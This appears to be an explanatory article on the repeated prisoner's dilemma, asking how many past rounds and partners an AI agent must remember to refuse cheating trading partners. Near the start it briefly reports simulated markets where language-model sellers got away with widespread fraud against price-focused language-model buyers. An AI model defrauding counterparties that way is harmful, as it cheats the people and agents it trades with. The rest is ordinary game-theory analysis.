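# How much interaction history must AI agents keep to exclude defecting partners?

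## What do memory and refusal mean in a repeated game?

When agents deal with one another repeatedly, those that keep their bargains can protect themselves by refusing to deal with cheats. To do this, an agent must remember enough to recognise a cheat. Much of what researchers know about how much memory this takes comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small model that dates from 1950 and fits a good deal of ordinary commerce.

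Suppose an AI agent that buys printer toner for a small office finds a seller with a good price. Last month somebody took the office's money and sent nothing, and it may have been this seller. If the agent still has a note of that order, under a name it can match to this seller's, it can refuse to buy. If two hundred later orders have pushed the note out of its memory, it will probably pay again.

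Agents already trade in roughly this way. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let agents built on its Claude models haggle for a week over the belongings of 69 employees, and they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees were colleagues, and Anthropic had not set up the market to be adversarial. Among strangers, the worry is fraud. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported that a group of global banks had warned that shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections. Repeated trading doesn't prevent fraud by itself. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language-model sellers got away with widespread fraud over many rounds, apparently because the language-model buyers chose mostly on price.

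### The game and its standard strategies

Suppose the toner and the payment cross in the post, so that each side acts before it sees what the other has done. The buyer can pay honestly or send a payment that it later reverses. The seller can ship the toner or an empty box. Honest dealing counts as cooperating and cheating as defecting. These are the usual points, the buyer's first:

| | Seller ships (cooperates) | Seller cheats (defects) |
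|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays (cooperates) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer cheats (defects) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In game theory, a player gets T (here 5 points) for defecting on a cooperator, R (3) for mutual cooperation, P (1) for mutual defection and S (0) for cooperating with a defector. The buyer scores more by cheating whatever the seller does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the toner comes and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The same is true for the seller, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S lead to the same result. For repeated play, theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that the players can't do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating every time.

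Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can respond tomorrow to today's move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. In theory they should have, because nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. Nothing in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

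Most theorists avoid the problem by not setting the number of rounds in advance. Instead, they set a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that there will be another. A partnership lasts two rounds on average at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9.

Four strategies appear often in this literature. Two of them, always cooperating and always defecting, ignore the past. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's move from the previous round. A grim-trigger player cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the partnership.

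A tit-for-tat player who plays five rounds against a constant defector cooperates in the first round and gets 0, then defects and gets 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 4. The defector gets 5 and then four 1s, for a total of 9. A grim-trigger player would also lose 4 to 9, and one who always cooperates would lose 0 to 25. Two tit-for-tat players would score 15 each, so a defector who beats tit-for-tat 9 to 4 still earns much less than a player in a cooperating pair.

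Is it ever worth cheating a grim-trigger player? A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects takes T once. After that the partner never cooperates again, so the best available is P in each remaining round, and the expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

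At δ = 0.5, cooperating and cheating are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14, while at δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In a swap where each side values what it gets at three times what it gives up, the payoffs become 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a continuation probability of one third is enough to sustain cooperation.

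All of this assumes that the cheat has to stay with the partner it cheated and that the partner remembers, but neither assumption is safe in a market.

### Depth, breadth and shared records

Researchers use the word "memory" for quite different things, and an agent can have plenty of one and none of another.

Memory depth is how many past rounds with a given partner a player can use. Tit-for-tat needs a depth of one. Grim trigger needs only one stored bit per partner, recording whether that partner has ever defected, even if the defection happened hundreds of rounds ago. If nobody makes mistakes, a grim-trigger player can do without the bit and choose its next move from both players' moves in the last round, because it would have defected in that round only if its partner had defected earlier.

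Memory breadth is the number of different partners a player can remember at once, and tit-for-tat needs more of it than it seems to. The strategy became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which each pair of programs played its rounds in one unbroken run, so a program had to track only one partner at a time. If the same rounds are scattered across a market, the player must remember one move per partner. A buyer that deals with 400 sellers in no particular order needs 400 entries, each matched to the right seller. Tit-for-tat is usually described as if the player already had these entries.

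In *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, Çetin and Bingol (2014) varied breadth, the number of other players each player can remember. A player whose memory is full has to forget someone to remember anyone new. They found a critical memory threshold, a breadth above which cooperators earn more on average than defectors. Depth hardly matters in their model because every player either always cooperates or always defects, so one meeting is enough to tell which.

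An agent can also use a shared record, which is information about a player's past conduct that others besides its direct partners can read, such as a seller's ratings or a common blocklist. Suppose 100 buyers and 10 dishonest sellers keep meeting at random. If every buyer relies on its own experience, each must be cheated once by every seller before it knows them all, which makes 1,000 frauds. With a record that is accurate, instantly updated and read by everyone, each seller would defraud only one buyer before the rest knew to avoid it, which makes 10. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) deliberately excludes such information. Its players learn nothing about a new partner's past, so that the effect of partner choice can be studied without norms and reputation, which could also sustain cooperation.

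### Refusing, leaving and choosing

Memory protects an agent only if the agent can act on what it remembers. In the plain repeated game, an agent can respond to defection only by defecting back. Models of partner choice add other responses, which use memory in different ways.

Refusal means declining to play an assigned partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which refusing is a third move, with a payoff between P and R. If refusing earns 2, defecting is no longer always the best reply, because it earns only 1 against a known defector. A sensible player takes part only if it expects its partner to cooperate. John Batali and Philip Kitcher studied a strategy for this game called Discriminating Altruist, which cooperates with anyone who has never defected against it and refuses to play everyone else. An agent that remembers only the last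 two rounds cannot follow this strategy, because it would forget older defections.

The payoff from refusing to play varies from model to model. In Çetin and Bingol's version, both players get 0 points from a refused round, and a cooperator also gets 0 when its partner defects. Refusing a defector therefore gains the cooperator nothing and only denies the defector its 5 points. Real buyers usually gain more from refusing, because a customer who leaves a dishonest car dealer can bargain with another dealer.

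Leaving means ending a running partnership and getting a new partner. It requires much less memory than refusal, because an agent that leaves after being cheated needs to remember only one round with one partner. But defectors can leave too. In the model of Graser and colleagues, either player may leave after any round, and both then return to a pool that pairs players at random. A defector can cheat, leave, and collect T from the next partner, who doesn't know its history. Grim trigger fails because it can't punish a player who has left. Tit-for-tat and every other strategy that cooperates from the first round also fail, unless the players begin with a trust-building phase in which they give up enough payoff to make cheating and leaving unprofitable.

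An agent may also seek out partners instead of waiting for them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) modelled a population of fixed cooperators and defectors who chose their own partners and were more likely to choose someone again if earlier rounds with that partner had given them higher payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both types learned to choose cooperators. Defectors then played only when they chose a partner themselves, while cooperators also played whenever someone chose them. Cooperators earned more overall, even though they could not refuse defectors who chose them.

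### What counts as beating a defector

In a match between two players, no one can outscore a player who always defects. Each round, the defector scores either 5 to its partner's 0 or 1 to its partner's 1, so it never finishes behind. Researchers who write that cooperators beat defectors use "beat" in other senses, which vary from one researcher to another.

Çetin and Bingol count a strategy as doing better when it earns a higher average payoff in a population whose members never change. In the five-round match, for example, suppose half of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and players are paired at random. Tit-for-tat players average 9.5 points per match and defectors average 7. Tit-for-tat players stay ahead if they make up more than one seventh of the population. Below that share, they meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors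 in the first round.

A game theorist is more likely to ask whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when everyone follows it, no single player can gain by switching. A strategy can fail this test even when its average score is excellent. In a population made up entirely of tit-for-tat players, a newcomer who always defects scores 9 per match, while the residents score 15 among themselves. But a newcomer who knows that matches last five rounds can cooperate four times, defect in the fifth, and score 17. Comparing only cooperators with constant defectors would miss this strategy. Always defecting passes the test, since nobody gains by being the only cooperator, so a strategy can be an equilibrium without producing cooperation. When partnerships are likely enough to continue, there are equilibria with any amount of cooperation, from none to complete.

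Biologists tend to care about whether a strategy survives evolution. Strategies that score above average spread, those that score below it shrink, and mutation occasionally introduces new ones. If numbers grow in proportion to scores, the tit-for-tat half of the mixed population rises to about 58 percent in one generation. Had it started at 10 percent, it would have shrunk. Even a strategy that takes over the whole population can be displaced. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, so such players can multiply by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and spread. Graser and colleagues report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded in two steps like this, whether or not players can leave. In their simulations no strategy stays dominant permanently, and they compare the average level of cooperation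 over a long run.

Even "evolutionarily stable" has had several meanings. Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat was stable, while others proved that no strategy in the repeated game could be. Later authors resolved the contradiction by noticing that the two sides had defined the term differently.

Results about memory come in all of these versions, so we can't assume that the amount of memory an agent needs in one model is the amount it needs in another. Çetin and Bingol's threshold determines which types will earn more in a population of fixed types, but it doesn't cover what a cleverer newcomer could do to that population. Graser and colleagues allow for almost any newcomer, but their players start afresh with each new partner and remember nothing about former ones.

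## How many past rounds with one partner does an agent need?

Remembering a single round is often enough to stop a familiar partner from profiting by defecting. A longer memory helps mainly when players make mistakes, and it also makes cooperation more likely to evolve. To look at memory depth alone, suppose the toner buyer has only one supplier and can't refuse an order or leave.

### Strategies that use one round

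A player with a depth of one remembers only what it and its partner did in the last round. There are four possible outcomes of that round, so its strategy consists of an opening move and a probability of cooperating after each outcome. Theorists call this a memory-one strategy and write the four probabilities as (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is its partner's. For example, p_CD is the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected.

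| Chance of cooperating after: | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A generous tit-for-tat player forgives some defections, here one in three. A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

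### Why a longer memory gains nothing against a fixed opponent

Remembering more than one round doesn't let an agent achieve a higher average score against a partner that reacts only to the last round. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. For every long-memory strategy the agent could use against such a partner, there is a memory-one strategy that gives both players exactly the same average scores.

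Suppose the seller plays tit-for-tat, and the buyer pays honestly three times, cheats once and starts again. In each cycle the buyer first gets 0, because the seller is still retaliating, and then 3, 3 and 5, for an average of 2.75. The buyer needs more than one round of memory to do this, because after mutual cooperation it sometimes pays and sometimes cheats. Now replace the longer memory with a coin. After mutual cooperation the buyer tosses the coin to decide whether to pay or cheat, and after anything else it pays. Half of all rounds still end in mutual cooperation, a quarter with the buyer cheated and a quarter with the seller cheated, so the buyer still averages 2.75. (It would have got 3 by paying every time.)

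The general proof works the same way. Call the forgetful player X and the other Y. Let H₀ be the recent history that both remember and H₁ the older history that only Y remembers. For each H₀, take Y's chance of cooperating and average it over all the older histories that could have come before:

P(Y cooperates | H₀) = Σ P(Y cooperates | H₀, H₁) × P(H₁ | H₀), summed over H₁.

A Y who cooperates at random with these probabilities produces each pair of moves as often as the long-memory Y does, because X's choice doesn't depend on H₁. The scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs, so Y's long memory doesn't change them.

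A player that remembers only the last round can exploit a partner with a perfect memory. In one of Press and Dyson's examples, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating and 0 after mutual defection. X's average gain above 1 point is then three times Y's, whatever Y does. Y does best by cooperating in every round, although X then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. X averages 3.73 points and Y 1.91. Even if Y remembers every round, it has no better reply, except to defect in the hope that X gives in. Y would be in a much stronger position if it could switch to another partner.

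The theorem is about scores against a given opponent. In the toner example, the fair coin works only because the seller plays tit-for-tat. Against a seller who always ships, a buyer on the same four-round cycle pays after two thirds of the rounds of mutual cooperation, so a memory-one buyer would need a biased coin to match it. Therefore, no single memory-one strategy can replace the longer memory against every seller. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) reports that memory-one players suffer from their limited memory when they face several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform them.

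The theorem also doesn't establish which strategies will evolve. A strategy that spreads soon meets many copies of itself, and *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that a long-memory strategy's payoff against itself may depend on how much it remembers. Extortionate strategies do badly against copies of themselves. According to *The Art of War*, strategies of Press and Dyson's kind are generally unstable in evolving populations, where a strategy's results against itself are crucial.

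### What one mistake does

The discussion so far assumes that nobody makes a mistake. Now suppose that two cooperating players use the same strategy and one of them defects by accident, perhaps because a payment fails. The table lists that player's move first, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Both players use | Before | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
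| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

After one mistake, the tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. If random mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

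Two generous tit-for-tat players leave the cycle as soon as one of them forgives a defection. The chance of forgiveness is one in three each time, so on average they retaliate twice before one forgives. Two win-stay, lose-shift players defect together for one round, then both return to cooperating because they treat 1 point as a loss. Neither strategy needs more than one round of memory to recover.

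Forgiveness loses an agent more points when its partner is a real defector. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates with a constant defector in a third of all rounds, so the defector averages 2.33 points per round. A win-stay lose-shift player cooperates in every other round, so the defector averages 3 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

### What longer memory adds

A player that remembers more rounds can punish for longer and still recover from mistakes. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies under which players keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to it within a limited number of rounds after a mistake, and defect for at least k rounds after a partner cheats them. They proved that any strategy meeting all three requirements amounts to a rule they call all-or-none, under which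 a player cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds.

When k is 1, this rule is win-stay lose-shift. When k is 2, both players defect for two rounds after a mistake and then resume cooperating. Against a constant defector, an all-or-none player cooperates once every k + 1 rounds, so the defector averages 3 points per round at k = 1, 2.33 at k = 2 and 2 at k = 3.

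Hilbe and colleagues also worked out how large k must be for the rule to be an equilibrium:

k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With the usual points, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so one round is just enough. The condition is easier to interpret in a donation game, where a player who cooperates gives up c points and its partner gains b points, with b larger than c. One round is enough if b is at least twice c. If b is 1.5 times c, players need two rounds. If it is only 1.1 times c, they need ten, because a short punishment doesn't deter cheating when there is little to gain from cooperating.

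The team then checked all 65,536 strategies with two rounds of memory and no randomness, assuming mistakes in 1 percent of moves. For benefits between one and ten times the cost, they found 11 strict equilibria with full cooperation. All were forms of the all-or-none rule, though three delayed punishment by a round. Another 15 equilibria led to constant defection.

Players who can randomise need less depth. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who react only to their partner's last n moves. They asked which of these strategies are never the first to defect and also leave a partner with nothing to gain by defecting. If players only count defections, and k of the last n moves were defections, the chance of cooperating must be no higher than

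1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

Suppose each side values what it gets at three times what it gives up. A player who remembers one round may then forgive a defection up to two thirds of the time. A player who remembers ten rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least one thirtieth for each defection it remembers. Such strategies exist for every memory length, even a single round, and they remain equilibria if the partner remembers more rounds.

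One round of memory can sustain cooperation, but longer memory seems to make cooperative strategies easier to find. As Glynatsi and colleagues recount, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that with longer memory, the set of cooperative strategies that can resist invaders becomes larger than the set that leads to mutual defection. Random mutation is then more likely to produce a stable cooperator. Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern among the strategies they studied. In their simulations of 100-player populations, cooperation rose as memory increased from one round to two and three. The rise was much smaller when players counted defections but ignored their order. The players that evolved also tended to punish a defection in the last round more than one from two rounds ago.

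These gains depend on group size. When several players share the benefits of cooperation, each gets back a smaller part of what it contributes, so defecting becomes more tempting. Punishing one defector without hurting everybody else also becomes harder. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) cites work suggesting that longer memories evolve more easily when few players take part in each game.

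Schmid and colleagues themselves studied pairs of learners with unequal memories. Some learners could use both players' last moves and others only their partner's. Each learner tried out random strategies and tended to keep those that paid better. When cooperating cost half of the benefit it gave, the average payoffs were as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Remembers both moves | Remembers only the partner's move |
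|---|---|---|
| Remembers both moves | 0.135, 0.135 | 0.091, 0.142 |
| Remembers only the partner's move | 0.142, 0.091 | 0.114, 0.114 |

The payoffs in this table form a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better with the smaller memory, though both would do better if both had the larger one. Schmid and colleagues explain that a learner with a smaller memory has fewer strategies to try, so it discovers defection sooner. The result concerns learning, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that already has a good strategy.

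Computer tournaments offer a broader but messier test. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random line-ups from a library of 195 strategies and ran each through four kinds of tournament. The share of past rounds a strategy used was only weakly correlated with how well it placed, at about 0.1 in ordinary tournaments and 0.08 in those where up to 10 percent of moves went wrong. Strategies that readily cooperated after mutual defection placed clearly worse in ordinary tournaments, with a correlation of 0.41.

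The correlation combines programs that use their memory well with programs that use it badly, so its weakness doesn't mean that memory is useless. Many of the top strategies in ordinary tournaments were developed through machine learning, and some of them could use the whole match history, but one memory-one strategy also made the top ten. In tournaments with mistakes, DBS, a program built to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, performed best. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper conclude that more history helps when opponents have patterns to exploit.

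Long memory looks more valuable in evolving populations. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated contests between every pair of 164 strategies, with successful players reproducing and replacing others. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player matches. Some of the strategies trained for these contests evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which they recognised their own kind.

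### When players forget

All of these players perfectly remember the rounds they keep, but people don't. In 1998 Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had people play the repeated game and gave half of them a memory task between rounds. *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) reports that players without the extra task seemed to use two rounds of history, while those with it used something close to tit-for-tat.

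Stevens and colleagues then tested whether people remember enough to play even tit-for-tat. They showed 216 participants in Berlin the names and faces of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, each of whom cooperated or defected at random. When a partner reappeared, participants had to say what that partner had done last time, and they earned 5 cents for a correct answer. They were wrong 9.5 percent of the time with 5 partners, 22.5 percent with 10 and 24 percent with 15. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent, so people with 10 or more partners did about as badly as if they had remembered half the time and guessed the other half. They remembered defections no better than cooperation.

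The number of earlier rounds with each partner made no difference to the error rate, but meeting other partners in between raised it. The researchers' fitted curve for the larger groups gives an error rate of about 8 percent with no meetings in between and 24 percent after ten. Even remembering only the last round with each partner becomes unreliable when an agent has to keep track of several partners.

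Stevens and colleagues tested how much these errors matter by simulating 99 players with nine strategies, including all five in the first table above. Each player met 10 partners for 10 rounds, and strategies with higher scores spread until only one remained. Grim trigger usually won when memory errors were few. When players forgot at the rates measured in the larger groups, constant defection won 83 percent of the simulations and grim trigger won the other 17 percent, and players cooperated in only 6.2 percent of interactions. When players forgot at the lower rate measured in people who had tracked five partners, they still cooperated in only 12.8 percent of interactions. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat also lost its dominance as soon as its players sometimes forgot a partner's last move.

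These simulations are probably too pessimistic about people. Stevens and colleagues gave each simulated player a rule that depends on what happened in the last round, but suggest that people may instead sort partners into types. The partners in the memory test also acted at random, so there were no types to learn. With a partner who nearly always cheats, someone could forget the last round and still know what to expect.

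Cooperation also depends on what a player does when it forgets. In the 2011 simulations, forgetful players remembered the opposite of what had happened. Later simulations by Stevens, Woike and colleagues in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting* compared two milder errors. Some players guessed both sides' moves at random, and others skipped the forgotten round and used the one before it. Without forgetting, 98 percent of moves were cooperative after 250 generations. Across all simulated conditions, the average was 62 percent for players who skipped and 17 percent for players who guessed.

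Guessing is especially harmful for grim-trigger players. Such a player defects after three of the four outcomes it might guess, so each guess has a 75 percent chance of starting a feud. If it goes back to an earlier round instead, it will usually find one in which a cooperative partner cooperated. Forgetting can even help if the partner defected by mistake in the lost round. An agent that can't find its latest record of a supplier should therefore use an older one rather than guess.

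Forgetting also does less harm when players meet some partners more often than others, because they meet their main partners again before they have forgotten much. In some of the simulations, each player had 33 of its 100 interactions with one partner and only one with each of the two partners it met least often. In one condition with guessing, forgetting cut cooperation by 71 percent, compared with 85 percent when players met all their partners equally often. The benefit was larger when players skipped rather than guessed.

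A player may also need memory to judge whether its own strategy is working. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, notes that most models assume a player knows its average payoff against everyone, and describes a model that drops this assumption. More memory always helped in this model, but remembering two or three past outcomes could already sustain reciprocal cooperation, according to Innovations Report's copy of the same summary.

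### How many rounds are enough to stop cooperating?

If nobody makes mistakes and the agent's records are reliable, one round is enough. An honest partner never defects first, so any partner that defects unprovoked is a cheat. The agent must also remember its own last move, or it may mistake retaliation for cheating.

When honest partners sometimes fail to deliver by mistake, the number of rounds an agent needs depends on how much their behavior differs from that of defectors. Suppose one partner in ten is a defector who cheats in 95 percent of rounds, and honest partners fail to deliver in 5 percent. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that it is a defector rises from 10 to 68 percent. If it defects again in the second, the chance rises to 98 percent. Two or three rounds are therefore enough to identify blatant cheats, but an agent that drops partners after one defection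 will lose some honest ones.

A subtler cheat takes longer to detect. If it defects in only 30 percent of rounds, the agent will need about 16 rounds on average to be 95 percent sure. As long as the partner's behaviour doesn't change, the agent needs to store only two running totals, the number of rounds played and the number of unprovoked defections. To judge only the last 16 rounds, it must keep the moves in order so that it knows which one to drop when a new one comes in.

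## How many partners must an agent remember for cooperators to beat defectors?

A buyer with one supplier needs very little memory to deter it from cheating, but a buyer with a hundred must also tell them apart, and it can refuse only the defectors it still remembers. By a rough estimate, in a population of 100 where one player in ten defects, cooperators who forget partners at random must be able to remember about 41 partners to earn more than the defectors. If they reserve their memory for defectors, they need to remember only four or five.

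*The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity* (2018) divides what a cooperative player must remember into "what", "who" and "when". It notes that most studies restrict how many past rounds players can use but overlook how many partners they have to track.

### Refusal with a record of everyone

Some early models of refusal put no limit on how many partners an agent could remember. Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, let simulated players choose and refuse partners. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (1994), in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a slightly simpler version step by step.

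Each player keeps one number for every other player, which is the payoff it expects from a game with them. At first it expects the same from everybody. In each round it offers a game to the player it expects most from. It then accepts every offer it receives, except those from players whose number has fallen below a fixed tolerance level. A player whose offer meets with a refusal gets a small payoff or penalty instead of a game, and so does a player who neither makes nor accepts an offer. After each encounter, the player updates its number for that partner:

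new expectation = ω × old expectation + (1 − ω) × latest payoff.

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old experience fades. Suppose a player starts by expecting 3 points from everyone, uses a weight of 0.7 and refuses anyone from whom it expects less than 1.6. If a partner cheats once, the player's expectation drops to 2.1. A second fraud in a row lowers it to 1.47, and the player refuses that partner from then on. A partner that cheats every other time lasts until its third fraud. But if a partner cheats every third time, the expectation never falls below about 1.63, because the two honest rounds in between raise it enough, so the player keeps accepting that partner's offers indefinitely.

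Stanley and colleagues found that mutual cooperation emerged sooner when players could choose and refuse partners than when everyone had to play everyone. According to Ashlock and colleagues' summary of those results, cooperators quickly found one another, and repeat defectors usually ended up with nobody willing to play them. Subtler cheats did better by finding victims and continuing to cheat them as often as the tolerance level allowed.

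In the follow-up simulations, with 30 players each, most populations evolved towards nearly full cooperation. Others settled into defecting a few times at first and then cooperating. When players were very intolerant, or when being refused or left out carried little penalty, some populations ended up with nobody playing anyone else.

Each of the 30 players had a number for each of the other 29, so these simulations don't show how few remembered partners would have been enough. Cox, Sluckin and Steele (1999), in *Effects of group size and memory on the evolution of cooperation*, studied much larger groups and concluded that cooperation can become dominant and stable even when each player has a limited number of interactions per round, as long as players can use information from several past rounds and refuse partners. They added that cooperators would need to store more information to manage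 so many relationships and would need more processing power to use it.

### A hundred players with limited memory

Çetin and Bingol simulated 100 players, each a permanent cooperator or defector, and varied how many partners each could remember. Pairs met at random and played for the usual points unless either player remembered the other as a defector and refused. Players therefore never refused strangers or partners they had forgotten.

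Every player has the same number of memory slots, M, and each slot holds one partner's type. Çetin and Bingol tried every value of M from 0 to 100 with every possible number of defectors, and averaged 20 runs of each combination. They did this once with an average of two meetings per pair of players and once with five.

The cooperators' earnings are easy to work out. Let d be the share of defectors, N the number of players and τ the average number of meetings per pair. Each player then has about τN meetings, or 500 when there are 100 players and five meetings per pair. A share 1 − d of these are with cooperators and earn a cooperator 3 points each. The others are with defectors and earn it nothing, because it gets 0 whether it refuses or lets itself be cheated. The average cooperator therefore earns

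3(1 − d)τN.

The number of memory slots does not appear in this formula.

Defectors do depend on how much others remember. If nobody remembers anything, they play in every meeting, getting 5 points from each cooperator and 1 from each defector, for an average total of

(5(1 − d) + d)τN = (5 − 4d)τN.

This is more than the cooperators earn at any value of d. If everybody remembers everyone, a defector gets only one game with each other player. Write C for the number of cooperators and D for the number of defectors. Once every pair has met, the defector has earned

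5C + (D − 1)

and it will earn nothing more, however long the market continues. With five meetings per pair, the totals are as follows:

| Defectors out of 100 | A cooperator earns | A defector earns if nobody remembers | A defector earns if everybody remembers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,350 | 2,300 | 459 |
| 50 | 750 | 1,500 | 299 |
| 90 | 150 | 700 | 139 |

The comparison also depends on how often players meet. With an average of two meetings per pair, cooperators earn 540, 300 and 60 points in the three populations. The defectors' totals with full memory fall only slightly, because about one pair in seven never meets. With 90 defectors, each would still earn around 120 points, twice as much as a cooperator. By this arithmetic, even perfect memory is not enough at two meetings per pair if more than about two thirds of players defect. At five meetings per pair, it is enough until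 about 91 percent defect. In Çetin and Bingol's simulations, cooperators also came out ahead in many more combinations of memory size and defector share when pairs met more often.

### Where the threshold lies

Çetin and Bingol used simulation to study the cases between no memory and full memory. They plotted the critical memory thresholds for different shares of defectors as curves without listing the values, but a short calculation that is not from their paper gives a rough idea of where the thresholds lie.

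Suppose that players forget at random and that the market has run long enough for all memories to fill up. A player with M slots then remembers any given partner with probability m = M/N. A defector who meets a cooperator gets to cheat it only if the cooperator has forgotten, which happens with probability 1 − m. Two defectors play only if both have forgotten, which has a probability of roughly (1 − m)². At the threshold, the two types earn the same per meeting:

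3(1 − d) = 5(1 − d)(1 − m) + d(1 − m)².

The solution is m = 0.41 when a tenth of players defect, 0.46 when half do and 0.64 when nine tenths do. With 100 players, that means 41, 46 and 64 memory slots. The last figure could be off by several slots because two defectors learn about each other in the same game, so their memories of each other are not independent.

The early rounds, when everyone's memory is still empty, also favour defectors. Counting these rounds raises the memory cooperators need to beat 10 defectors from 41 slots to about 43 if pairs meet five times, and to about 48 if they meet twice.

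Cooperators need to remember 41 players to hold their own against 10 defectors because they forget players at random, regardless of type. To remember four of the ten defectors, a player must therefore remember about four in ten of everybody. The same is true of any rule that ignores a partner's type. For example, an agent that always deletes its oldest entry would also need about 41 slots if its meetings were random. An agent that met the same few partners most of the time would probably need fewer.

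The temptation to cheat also affects m. When defectors are very rare, the formula reduces to m = 1 − R/T, which gives 40 percent with the usual payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cheating gains less and m falls to 25 percent.

At the threshold of 41 slots, cooperators that forget at random still fail to recognise a defector in 59 percent of their meetings with one. Cooperators and defectors score the same only because a defector who gets 5 points in 59 percent of these meetings averages about 3, which is what a cooperator gets from meeting another cooperator. To refuse known defectors in 95 percent of meetings, a player that forgets at random would need 95 slots.

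### Whom to forget first

Much of this memory is wasted on cooperators, whom a player in this model would accept even without remembering them. Çetin and Bingol compared five rules for choosing whom to forget: cooperators first, defectors first, anyone at random, a type chosen by coin toss, or whichever type was in the majority.

Forgetting cooperators first was the best rule in the simulations, in the sense that cooperators beat defectors over the widest range of memory sizes and defector shares, and forgetting defectors first was the worst. The calculation above can be extended to all five rules. Under each rule, cooperators must remember the same number of defectors, about 4 out of 10, 23 out of 50 or 57 out of 90, and the rules differ in how many slots go to cooperators as well. These are long-run estimates of the slots needed:

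| When memory is full | 10 defectors | 50 defectors | 90 defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget cooperators first | 4 | 23 | 57 |
| Forget anyone at random | 41 | 46 | 64 |
| Toss a coin between the types | 88 | 46 | 57 |
| Forget the majority type | 4 | no majority | 67 |
| Forget defectors first | 94 | 73 | 67 |

A player who forgets defectors first remembers hardly any of them until it has room for every cooperator, so with 90 cooperators, the first useful slot is the 91st. A player who forgets cooperators first soon remembers almost only defectors, though it may need one more slot than the table shows. In *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2016), players use a similar rule but must store every new partner, so a newly met cooperator can push out a defector if there is no other cooperator left to forget.

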